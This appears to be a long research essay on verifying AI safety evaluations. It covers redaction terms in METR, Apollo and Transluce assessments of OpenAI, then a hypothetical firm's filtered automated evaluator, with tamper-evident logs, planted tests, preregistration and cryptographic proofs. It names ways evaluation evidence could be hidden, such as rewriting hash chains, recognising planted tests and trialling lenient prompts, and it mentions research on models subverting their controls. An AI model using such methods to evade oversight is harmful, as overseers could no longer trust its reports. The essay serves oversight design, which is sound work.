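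The public report begins with a redaction summary statement, in which METR assures readers that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text says so. Readers can't tell from a blacked-out passage whether the missing information matters, but METR could because it had seen the material. The assurance is limited, though, because METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgment. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. An auditor makes a similar judgment about what is material, but has a professional standard to apply.

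METR also let every company leave silently, for any reason, at any point before approving non-public information for the report. As in Dye's model, readers can therefore infer almost nothing about a company from its absence. They know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined and then withdrew when it saw its private report. METR disclosed the option, presumably so that readers would not make too much of the participants' willingness to appear. It adds that its need for good relations with the companies influenced both its decision to offer the option and how hard it resisted redactions.

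METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A list of redactions would not capture these omissions, since the company did not remove anything. METR disclosed the practice but could only describe it in general terms.

The second assessment, of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, had tighter terms than the first. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review would check for confidential material, not for unwelcome conclusions, and METR reports that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. But METR also writes that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the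 evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR's note describes both how the company used its approval right, which was benign, and the legal power that right gave it. Readers need to know about the legal power because even an unused approval right can influence a text: an assessor who knows that the company can block a paragraph may never write it. Still, METR defends some review as reasonable, since companies will share technical details with outsiders only if they can prevent accidental publication.

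In the third assessment, from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions. They publicly disclosed this restriction and said they expected more transparency in future. Readers of the summary therefore know that something may be missing but can't tell where, how much, or whether it mattered.

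The Hugging Face investigation overlapped with this exercise and involved OpenAI and the same two non-profits. Its authors could mark most redactions and give OpenAI's reason for them. A general view at OpenAI of what outsiders may say can't easily explain the difference. One possible reason is that the monitoring exercise dealt with working defences, where even the position of a redaction might help an attacker.

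### The pledges and the November agreements

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the access of an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, made the case for such access later that month. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release, and so could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the gravest risks also depend on a company's procedures and monitoring, which nobody can examine by questioning a finished model.

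A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed organising the work around safety claims, which the developer states and the evaluators try to verify or falsify, reporting publicly. This helps disclosure because readers who have seen a published claim expect a verdict, and know what to ask about if none comes. METR published its own proposal in October. Mother Jones reports that METR wanted assessors ideally to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

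OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's offer of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and he thinks the company may be retreating to the weaker commitment. He still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to offer this much.

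The four agreements differ a good deal. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI itself uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can see a handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

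That term goes further than marking redactions, which cover only what the assessor has seen and written down. A declined request concerns evidence the assessor never received, so by publishing the request, Transluce shows readers a gap that the finished report might otherwise conceal. Transluce can do this only for evidence it knows or suspects exists, and the Hugging Face investigators did not know at first how much they were missing.

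Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell the public if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. Because this ban covers good and bad results alike, OpenAI can't use it to hide only the bad ones, and readers can't infer anything about the results from their absence. The complete findings, including those on internal models, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

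Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. Apollo plans two public reports, each covering methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

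Apollo Research calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of the pilot. A redaction may leave Apollo's conclusion unchanged, because Apollo has seen the evidence, but prevent readers from judging that conclusion for themselves. METR's redaction summary statement covers only whether redactions affect the evaluator's conclusion.

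A similar rule covers evidence at an earlier stage. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it could make the company look bad. The rule would be hard to enforce because OpenAI can still cite any ground Apollo accepted, such as security, and an unfavourable document will often fit one. Apollo would need to see the document to know the real reason it was withheld.

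Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This makes refusals visible, which should discourage OpenAI from refusing for a poor reason. There is also a fair argument for attestation, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour.

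But some conversations may never take place. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee outside the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who knows something awkward may therefore keep it to himself, and Apollo will have nothing to attest to and no refusal to report. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the list, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which might show them whom to ask.

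METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access and resources. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which Mother Jones quotes, that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. This is a real restriction, but anyone can see what is missing by comparing METR's October proposal with OpenAI's description.

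Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has the vaguest terms. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's work, though Goodfire will also publish findings as the collaboration progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outside readers have no particular report to expect, so they can't notice if one never appears.

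Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor. Some variation makes sense because the four are doing different jobs, but it makes the published reports harder to compare, because a passage missing from Transluce's report may not mean the same thing as one missing from Apollo's.

There is less to compare at the other companies. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot under its terms, including the silent exit. Anthropic was the first to make the September pledge. NPR points to METR's November 5 assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. That assessment has raised public concern about AI systems that build their successors, so outsiders have been able to publish uncomfortable findings about Anthropic. But publication alone doesn't show that the evaluators had an employee's access or could report every restriction. Those facts depend on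 the contract, which a pledge cannot replace.

### Apollo's complaint

Within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media about Apollo's access. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the post and a reply from Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research. Chen called it a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions continued.

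The two statements conflict less directly than they appear to. Meinke was describing the full scope as OpenAI had interpreted it, while Chen was describing the initial access OpenAI intended. OpenAI might have planned to give a small part of the access first and add more later, and Apollo might have thought that part was all it would get. In the reply as Faisal quotes it, Chen doesn't specify what the access would be.

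Another OpenAI employee disputed the size of the "part", according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). The employee, a member of the technical staff, said it was the complete training history of a frontier model. If so, Meinke's phrase understates the amount of evidence. But the history would still cover only one model, whereas OpenAI's announcement had offered Apollo "selected public and unreleased models" for the first stage. Apollo also planned to examine whether models attempted subversion during internal use, which a training record alone could not settle.

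In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale sided with Apollo, judging the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" and less than OpenAI had announced. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said even earlier that the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Under ISA 210, an auditor would have had to refuse the engagement if it expected the terms to lead to a disclaimer. Apollo, which had called the pilot an ambitious first step, went ahead. If AI assessors insisted on an auditor's terms, they might currently have nothing to assess.

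By early December the talks were continuing, and outsiders could not settle who was right about the access, but they could see what the dispute was about and how OpenAI answered. Apollo's right to discuss its conditions probably made it easier for Apollo to speak up before its first report, when OpenAI could still change the access. As after a change of auditor, both parties put their accounts on record, but here no regulator required the statements or set their contents. Chen's displeasure also shows that using the right can cause friction with the developer, so an assessor that hopes to be invited back may say nothing about a smaller restriction.

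### A disclosure statement for an automated evaluator

An automated evaluator can't use a right like Apollo's. If Northmoor's evaluator wrote "the team removed 400 transcripts this week", that sentence would pass through the same team, which could delete it or instruct the evaluator never to write it. The evaluator also has no social media account, lawyer or other clients. The supervisor therefore has to have a duty to tell the recipient what was withheld, in a statement signed by a named person.

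Standard forms for human-led assessments offer a starting point. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang, Reuel and Casper, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report cover six matters: who the auditors are, the scope, the methods, the access they had, the integrity of the process, and how others can review the work. The paper found that most existing reports left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the level of access. A fixed form makes such omissions easier to notice because they appear as blank fields.

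For an automated evaluator, the auditor's identity becomes the exact model version and the name of whoever operates it. Access becomes a count of the records it received out of those that existed. The integrity of the process covers every change to its instructions, threshold or model, and every run that somebody started. For one week at Northmoor, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | This week |
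|---|---|
| Transcripts that the agents produced | 10,000 |
| Transcripts that the evaluator read | 9,600 |
| Reason for leaving out the other 400 | Customers' medical data |
| Runs started and completed | 2 started, 1 completed (the first crashed) |
| Flags raised | 140 |
| Flags discarded as false alarms | 100 |
| Findings passed on in full | 36 |
| Findings shortened | 3, to protect an unfinished security repair |
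| Findings withheld | 1, to protect a trade secret |
| Changes to instructions, threshold or model | 1 change of wording, on Wednesday |
| Flags on the same 500 transcripts, old and new wording | 7 old, 5 new |

The form reveals no trade secrets to the committee, and the team can fill it in within minutes if its software keeps the counts. The committee can then ask who decided that the 400 transcripts were too sensitive, or what the two lost flags were about. It can also follow the entries over time and notice if a finding about the same product is withheld every week, even though a single withheld finding would be unremarkable.

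The entry for changes borrows from the auditor-change rule. When a company replaces an auditor, the former auditor's letter gives investors a second account. A replaced model can't be trusted to write such a letter, since the company could prompt it to agree, but the company can run the old and new versions on the same transcripts and report both results. In some ways this comparison is better than a letter, because it measures what the change did. The rule should require it before the switch, while the old version still exists. The recipient should choose the transcripts, because the team could otherwise pick 500 on which the two versions happen to agree.

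Counts would not have exposed the ten real findings that Northmoor's team once filed with the false alarms, because the numbers on the form would still have added up. Somebody outside the team has to reread some of the discarded flags to catch this. A random sample of 20 of that week's 110 discarded flags has about an 88% chance of including at least one of the ten real findings. Rereading the sample takes five hours at 15 minutes a flag. One misfiled finding could be an honest mistake, but it gives the committee a reason to read the other 90 flags.

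The same person could read the withheld and shortened findings and state whether they change the overall picture, as METR did for its risk report. Another model could compare the full and edited versions in seconds, but the supervisor would probably configure that model too, and it might be as lenient as the reviewing agent in the Hugging Face investigation. Transluce's arrangement suggests a better division, in which a small trusted body receives everything and the wider audience receives the edited version. At Northmoor, one member of the safety committee with suitable clearance might be enough.

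In one respect, a supervisor has weaker grounds for restricting an automated evaluator than a human one. CNA notes that AI companies worry about outside staff taking proprietary information to rivals. An automated evaluator that runs on the company's own machines doesn't go on to work for a competitor, so the company can let it read source code or internal messages that it would hesitate to show Apollo. The company may still have to edit what it shares externally, but if it cites confidentiality for keeping records from the evaluator itself, the recipient should ask for a more specific reason.

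A disclosure duty can also backfire. If the team has to list every discarded flag, it may raise the threshold so that fewer flags appear, or it may bury the committee in detail, as a thousand pages of weak AI analysis would. If every report carries the same sentence about confidentiality, readers will soon skip it. The form above therefore keeps the entries few and numerical, and it includes a question about changes to the threshold.

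The committee still depends on the team to report the first number in the table accurately. If the agents produced 10,000 transcripts and the team reports 9,600, the other 400 never appear as missing, and every later entry looks complete.

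## Logs and tests that reveal missing reports

To rely on the counts in Northmoor's disclosure form, the safety committee needs a record that the security team can't change afterwards. Cryptographers worked out how to build one decades ago. Making sure the record is complete is harder, because no calculation on it can reveal an event that nobody entered.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log uses hashes to let a checker detect whether anyone has deleted or altered an entry after writing it. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same hash. Someone who holds a transcript's hash can therefore check whether a file is the same transcript.

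The next step is to chain the entries together. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log of AI agents' actions in which each row contains a sequence number, the hash of the previous row, and a hash of its own content combined with both. Suppose row 31 of Northmoor's log holds a finding about the product close to release. If the team deletes that row, row 32 still contains its hash, so checking the chain reveals the deletion. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a similar chain with 500 alterations, deletions, reorderings and forgeries in ten-entry logs, and detected all of them.

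In that test, the attacker lacked the secret key used to compute the hashes. At Northmoor, the team that wants to remove row 31 would probably hold the key. It could delete the row, recompute every later hash in moments and present an unbroken chain. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that only a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere can expose a complete rewrite. Northmoor therefore has to deposit that hash with an outside party, such as the committee's lawyers or a public time-stamping service. The team can still rewrite anything it entered since the last deposit, so hourly deposits protect more of the log than weekly ones.

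A simple chain is slow to check when the log is long. To prove that row 31 belongs to a log of a million rows, the team would have to supply all the rows after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until a single hash remains, called the root. Eight entries take three rounds. To check entry 3, the committee needs the entry itself and three hashes: those of entry 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. It combines them in order and compares the result with the deposited root. Each further hash doubles the size of the log that a proof can cover. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, are enough for a million entries. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

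### Certificate Transparency

The web already uses such logs on a large scale. When a browser opens a secure site, it checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. If criminals trick or hack an authority, they can obtain a certificate for somebody else's site and impersonate it. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities record the certificates they issue in public Merkle-tree logs, and site owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Chrome and Safari reject new certificates without evidence that they were logged. The log operator can also prove that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged, using what *Right to History* calls a consistency proof.

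A dishonest log operator could still keep two trees, showing a victim's browser one that includes the false certificate and the site owner one that doesn't. Each tree would pass every mathematical check. Outsiders can catch the operator only by comparing the roots they have received, because two different signed roots for a log of the same size prove that the operator showed people different records. Engineers call this exchange "gossip" and the outside parties that vouch for a root "witnesses". *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI decisions, draws a similar lesson from Sigstore, a service for signing software: signatures are useful in practice only alongside public records that others can monitor.

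Northmoor could try the same trick by showing its committee a log of 9,600 transcripts and a regulator a log of 10,000. To catch this, the committee and the regulator would need to compare the roots of their logs, or both read the root from one public place.

The precedent is less useful for detecting missing findings, however, because nobody outside Northmoor knows what to look for. Site owners look for certificates that should not exist, and they can recognize them because they know which ones they requested. The browsers' rule is easier to copy. The committee can refuse to approve a release without a logged evaluation, which gives the team a reason to log one.

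### What the log should contain

To expose the kinds of quiet narrowing open to a supervisor, Northmoor's log would need at least these entries:

| Entry | What a checker can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the evaluator's model | Whether somebody replaced or retrained it |
| Full instructions, scoring criteria and threshold | Whether the standard changed, and when |
| Hash of every transcript supplied | Whether somebody truncated or removed evidence |
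| Every run started, including crashes, with its random seed | Whether the team repeated a run until it liked the result |
| Raw findings, and the score of every transcript | What the evaluator flagged before anyone reviewed it |
| Each later edit, its author and the reason | Who softened a finding |
| Time at which the recipient received the report | Whether the report came too late to be useful |

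The software should write each log entry as the event happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compliance guidance calls for this because a record reconstructed afterward can leave out whatever went wrong.

Current practice falls well short. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades how well records are protected, from no protection through append-only and hash-chained records to digitally signed ones. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

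The EU AI Act requires less than the table does. Article 12 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*) requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. But the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who would write them. A company could therefore satisfy the article with a log that it alone writes, stores and can rewrite. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a software company's guide, gives the minimum retention period as six months, which might be too short for an investigation that starts late.

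These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment that entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and migration, and from August 2, 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. In September 2026, Zhao found that the international logging standard was still a final draft and that its European counterpart was awaiting approval. Even after 2027, the duties would probably not cover Northmoor's evaluator, because checking a company's own coding agents isn't one of the listed uses.

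### Why an intact log can be incomplete

A tamper-evident log can prove that nobody changed the entries after the last deposit, but not that the entries are complete. Zhao shows this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails with permission and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email without permission and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, with the same signatures, hashes and deposited roots, so no method that reads only the log can tell which history happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes one such recorder, lists completeness as "an explicit non-goal".

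A single raw finding in Northmoor's log that is missing from the report disproves the claim that the team passed everything on. But the committee can never confirm that claim from the team's log alone, however many entries it checks.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and usually write the record of what the agents did. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made it write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain verified as intact all 28 times. A record can also be incomplete without anyone being dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran unmodified, left model replies out of its record in 19 of 28 runs because it rejected them and didn't record the rejection.

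Careful readers still miss many altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and gave the originals and the altered copies to separate readers. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records as altered, along with 5% of the originals. A panel of human volunteers did worse, flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

Comparing the original record with a second one worked much better. An agent has to call a model and act on its environment to do anything, so the researchers logged both from outside the harness and had a program compare this second record with the original. In tests with rules fixed in advance, the program reported 64 of 66 alterations. It never wrongly reported invented material in the 84 clean records. It reported omissions in 15 of them, and those records were in fact missing calls that had been dropped. In an earlier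 test, the program found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. They reduced this to one by adding exemptions, some of them after reading the records. An AI attacker that knew the rules also got 35 false entries past the program by repeating genuine sentences, until a one-line fix stopped it.

At Northmoor, the second record could come from the servers that run the agents' model. If the servers handled 10,000 jobs and the team's log contains 9,600, somebody has to account for the other 400. The evaluator also has to call a model, so its abandoned runs would appear in the servers' records too.

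All this depends on who keeps the second record. Dai and colleagues assume an honest operator, and in Northmoor's case the operator is the supervisor. As a further check, they compared their ledger with the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and every one matched exactly. A company that buys its model from an outside provider can use such copies, but a large developer that runs its own model would need another department or, better, another company to keep the second record.

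Even a complete record of events leaves out an evaluation that the supervisor should have run and never started.

### Registering evaluations before they run

A supervisor can make a missing evaluation visible by logging the plan before the evaluation runs. On Monday, Northmoor's team would register the evaluator's version, instructions and threshold, the transcripts it will read, the number of runs, the rule for combining their results and the date the report is due. If no report arrives on Friday, the committee knows that one is missing. The team also can't run the evaluator five times and present the most favourable result as the only one.

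Medicine has the best-known experience with registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Registration required them to declare the main outcome publicly. Without it, they could measure several outcomes and present the most successful one as the main result.

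Nobody chose at random which trials to register, and everything published after 2000 was registered, so any other change around that time could have contributed to the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found no support for some alternative explanations. The share of trials that compared a drug with a placebo hardly changed, and industry funding was common in the later trials, which should have favoured positive results. But reporting standards also became stricter, and they mention the argument that fewer effective heart drugs were in development. According to their table, 18 of the 25 registered trials began before the public registry opened in 2000, so those trials were registered before publication but after the work had begun.

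A low rate of success may also be normal for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 mega-trials significantly favoured the treatment on their main outcome. The most persuasive evidence for the effect of registration is that 12 of the 25 trials in the later group reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Without a declared main outcome, almost half of the group might have been able to claim success, not far below the earlier 57%.

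Cheating on registration would be easier with an automated evaluator than with a heart trial. A trial takes years and thousands of patients, so nobody can secretly run it first to see the result. Northmoor's team could try 12 prompts on Sunday night and register the most lenient one on Monday. The committee can make this harder by choosing the sample of transcripts only after the team has registered the plan, but a lenient prompt will usually be lenient on new transcripts too. The independent record of model calls is still necessary because it would show Sunday's runs.

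The rule also has to allow new searches after the work begins. The Hugging Face investigators added their search for tampering partway through, and a fixed plan would have ruled it out. The supervisor only needs to log the new search as an addition, with the date and reason, so that readers can tell it from the original plan.

### Planted tests

A planted test is a known problem inserted to check whether the evaluator detects it and whether the report reaches the recipient. Airport software similarly adds fake weapon images to luggage X-rays, which mainly tests the screener. The committee also wants to know what happens to a finding after the evaluator reports it.

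Suppose a member of Northmoor's committee plants 30 violations over several months, the evaluator catches them all, and the security team discards 10% of findings at random. The chance that all 30 reach the committee is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%, so there is a 96% chance that at least one goes missing. Rarer filtering is much harder to detect. If the team discards 1% of findings, 30 tests have only a 26% chance of revealing it, and the committee would need about 300 tests for a 95% chance.

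The calculation also assumes that the team treats planted and real findings alike. If it recognises a planted finding, it will pass it on.

| Share of planted tests that the team recognises | Chance that at least one of 30 goes missing |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Half | 79% |
| 90% | 26% |
| All | 0% |

If the team recognises every test, the committee is worse off than with no tests, because 30 reports out of 30 look like proof of honesty. The team has a good chance of spotting an invented transcript, because checking a flag normally means looking up the agent's job, the files it touched and the person who requested the work, and an invented transcript has none of these. A convincing test therefore needs help from an engineer outside the security team, who can run a real agent on a harmless task in a sealed-off system. The planter should also deposit a hash of the list of tests in advance,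 so that nobody can add to the list later or dismiss a real finding as a test.

The evaluator's own mistakes make the result harder to interpret. If it catches only 80% of violations, an honest team will pass on about 24 of the 30 tests, while a team that discards a tenth of findings will pass on about 22. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of two. But if the log holds the raw findings, the committee can check whether the evaluator raised each missing test. If the team discards a tenth of findings, there is still a 92% chance that the log will show at least one test that the evaluator caught and the team didn't pass on.

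Supervisors who filter reports are also likely to target particular findings. If Northmoor's team hides only findings about the product close to release, 30 tests about other products won't detect it. One test about that product would expose the team if the evaluator found the planted problem and the team didn't recognise it as a test. The committee should therefore plant problems where the team has most reason to hide them.

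Planted tests of AI evaluators exist mostly inside companies or in research. OpenAI's tests of its own monitor show whether the monitor works, but not whether its reports reach anyone outside the company. To test whether auditors reach the right verdict, Zhao proposes planting known violations, then deleting records and re-signing the shortened log. Zhao has not yet run this test.

### Independent reruns

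If the log records the evaluator's version, its instructions and the hashes of its evidence, an outside party can repeat the evaluation without relying on the supervisor's account of the result. The outside party can use the hashes to check whether it has received the original transcripts. It also needs the same model, so somebody must have kept a copy.

Two runs with the same prompt won't match exactly, so the parties should agree beforehand on how much disagreement is normal. Suppose Northmoor's transcripts contain 50 violations and the evaluator has an 80% chance of catching each one. Runs will then typically catch between 37 and 43. If the team secretly used a more lenient prompt than the one it logged and reports 30, a rerun with the logged prompt will show a gap too large to be due to chance. Someone still has to check the rerun's flags by hand, but using a random sample of transcripts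 keeps the work manageable.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that lasting access to the same model version lets outsiders replicate results and stops developers from picking their best runs. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer could swap versions between a test and public release. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. The identifier would have to be tied to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), for example by a hash, or the developer could reuse it for a different version.

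An outside party may need to see more than a model's answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested whether an auditor could tell when a developer had replaced a model's real response with its response to a different input. Access to the model's internal layers was the decisive factor, more than extra queries or computing power. The test used 1,500 small classifiers, so the result may not hold for large language models. The paper also points out that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun its behaviour.

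### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

A rerun requires the supervisor to hand over the evaluator and the evidence. Researchers have been working on ways to verify the original run without the supervisor handing over either.

One approach uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the software in this region and signs the result with a key that its manufacturer built in. An outsider can check this signed statement, called an attestation, against a list of approved software. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used such a region to run safety benchmarks. The developer loads an encrypted model, the auditor loads encrypted tests, and neither sees the other's material. The region runs the tests and publishes the score in a transparency log, with an attestation that ties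 it to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed region, $2.61 on the same type of processor without it, and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The full system thus cost about 48 times as much as normal use, although the paper's introduction gives 21.7, which is the ratio without the sealed region. Compression also lowered the model's accuracy on one benchmark from 58.9% to 51.4%. The researchers expect graphics processors with built-in protection to cut the extra cost to about five times, but they haven't measured this.

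*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes the same technique for an automated evaluator that scores grant applications. Each score would come with a signed record of the model, the scoring criteria, the prompt, the application and the output. Applicants could not read the criteria and tailor their proposals to them, but an appeal board could confirm that the agency had used the approved version. Bicakci stresses that the record would not show that the score was fair. Applicants could also check the record themselves by comparing its hash of the application with the hash of their own copy. Nobody outside Northmoor can make the same check there, because nobody outside has copies of the agents' transcripts.

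Users of secure hardware have to trust its manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack such chips. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. The supervisor first publishes a commitment, which ties it to a specific set of model weights without revealing them. It can then prove that those weights produced a given output while keeping them secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends this to evaluation results, so an auditor can confirm that a committed model reaches a claimed score on a given set of texts without learning anything else about the model.

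These proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves each layer of a model separately, reports about 22 milliseconds to verify a 12-layer model. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to produce a proof for one token on a model with 13 billion parameters, according to figures collected in *DiFR* (2025). At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. If Northmoor's evaluator wrote only 100 tokens on each of its 10,000 transcripts, one week's proofs would take about 25 years on the same equipment.

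*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a much faster method than zkLLM. On a model with 7 billion parameters, zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a proof, while the new method committed to the whole computation in about 6 milliseconds and produced each piece of the proof in less than a millisecond. It is faster because it replaces standard cryptographic assumptions with an assumption about how easily the internal computations of different models can be told apart. That assumption may be enough for routine checks, but a supervisor with a great deal to hide would have a reason to look for cases where it fails.

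For now, using secure hardware for a random sample of runs is probably more practical. But both methods verify only what happened to the material the supervisor supplied. If Northmoor leaves out 400 of 10,000 transcripts, the attestation will still be valid even though the evaluation is incomplete.

### Confidentiality, cost and unread logs

If companies worry that a detailed log would expose their secrets, the log can hold hashes in place of transcripts, and the outside party needs to receive only the root. The team should add random data to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspects an entry reads "no findings" could hash that phrase and look for a match. The team can also delete personal data without breaking the log. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old rows but keeps their hashes and records the deletion as a new row, so the chain can still be checked.

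A competitor might still infer from the number and timing of runs that a release is near, which is a good reason to show these details to the committee and not to the public. The evaluator's side also needs secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers could train on test questions they have seen, and a planted test is useless once the supervisor knows about it.

Keeping logs takes modest resources compared with cryptographic proofs. Dai and colleagues needed a second record only 1.08 times as large as the records it checked, although their own storage method raised this to 2.78. Their system took about 230 lines of standard code, plus a short set of rules for each record format. Staff time is likely to be a larger burden. If each flag takes 15 minutes to check, 30 planted tests take up seven and a half hours of the security team's time, in addition to the time needed to invent them.

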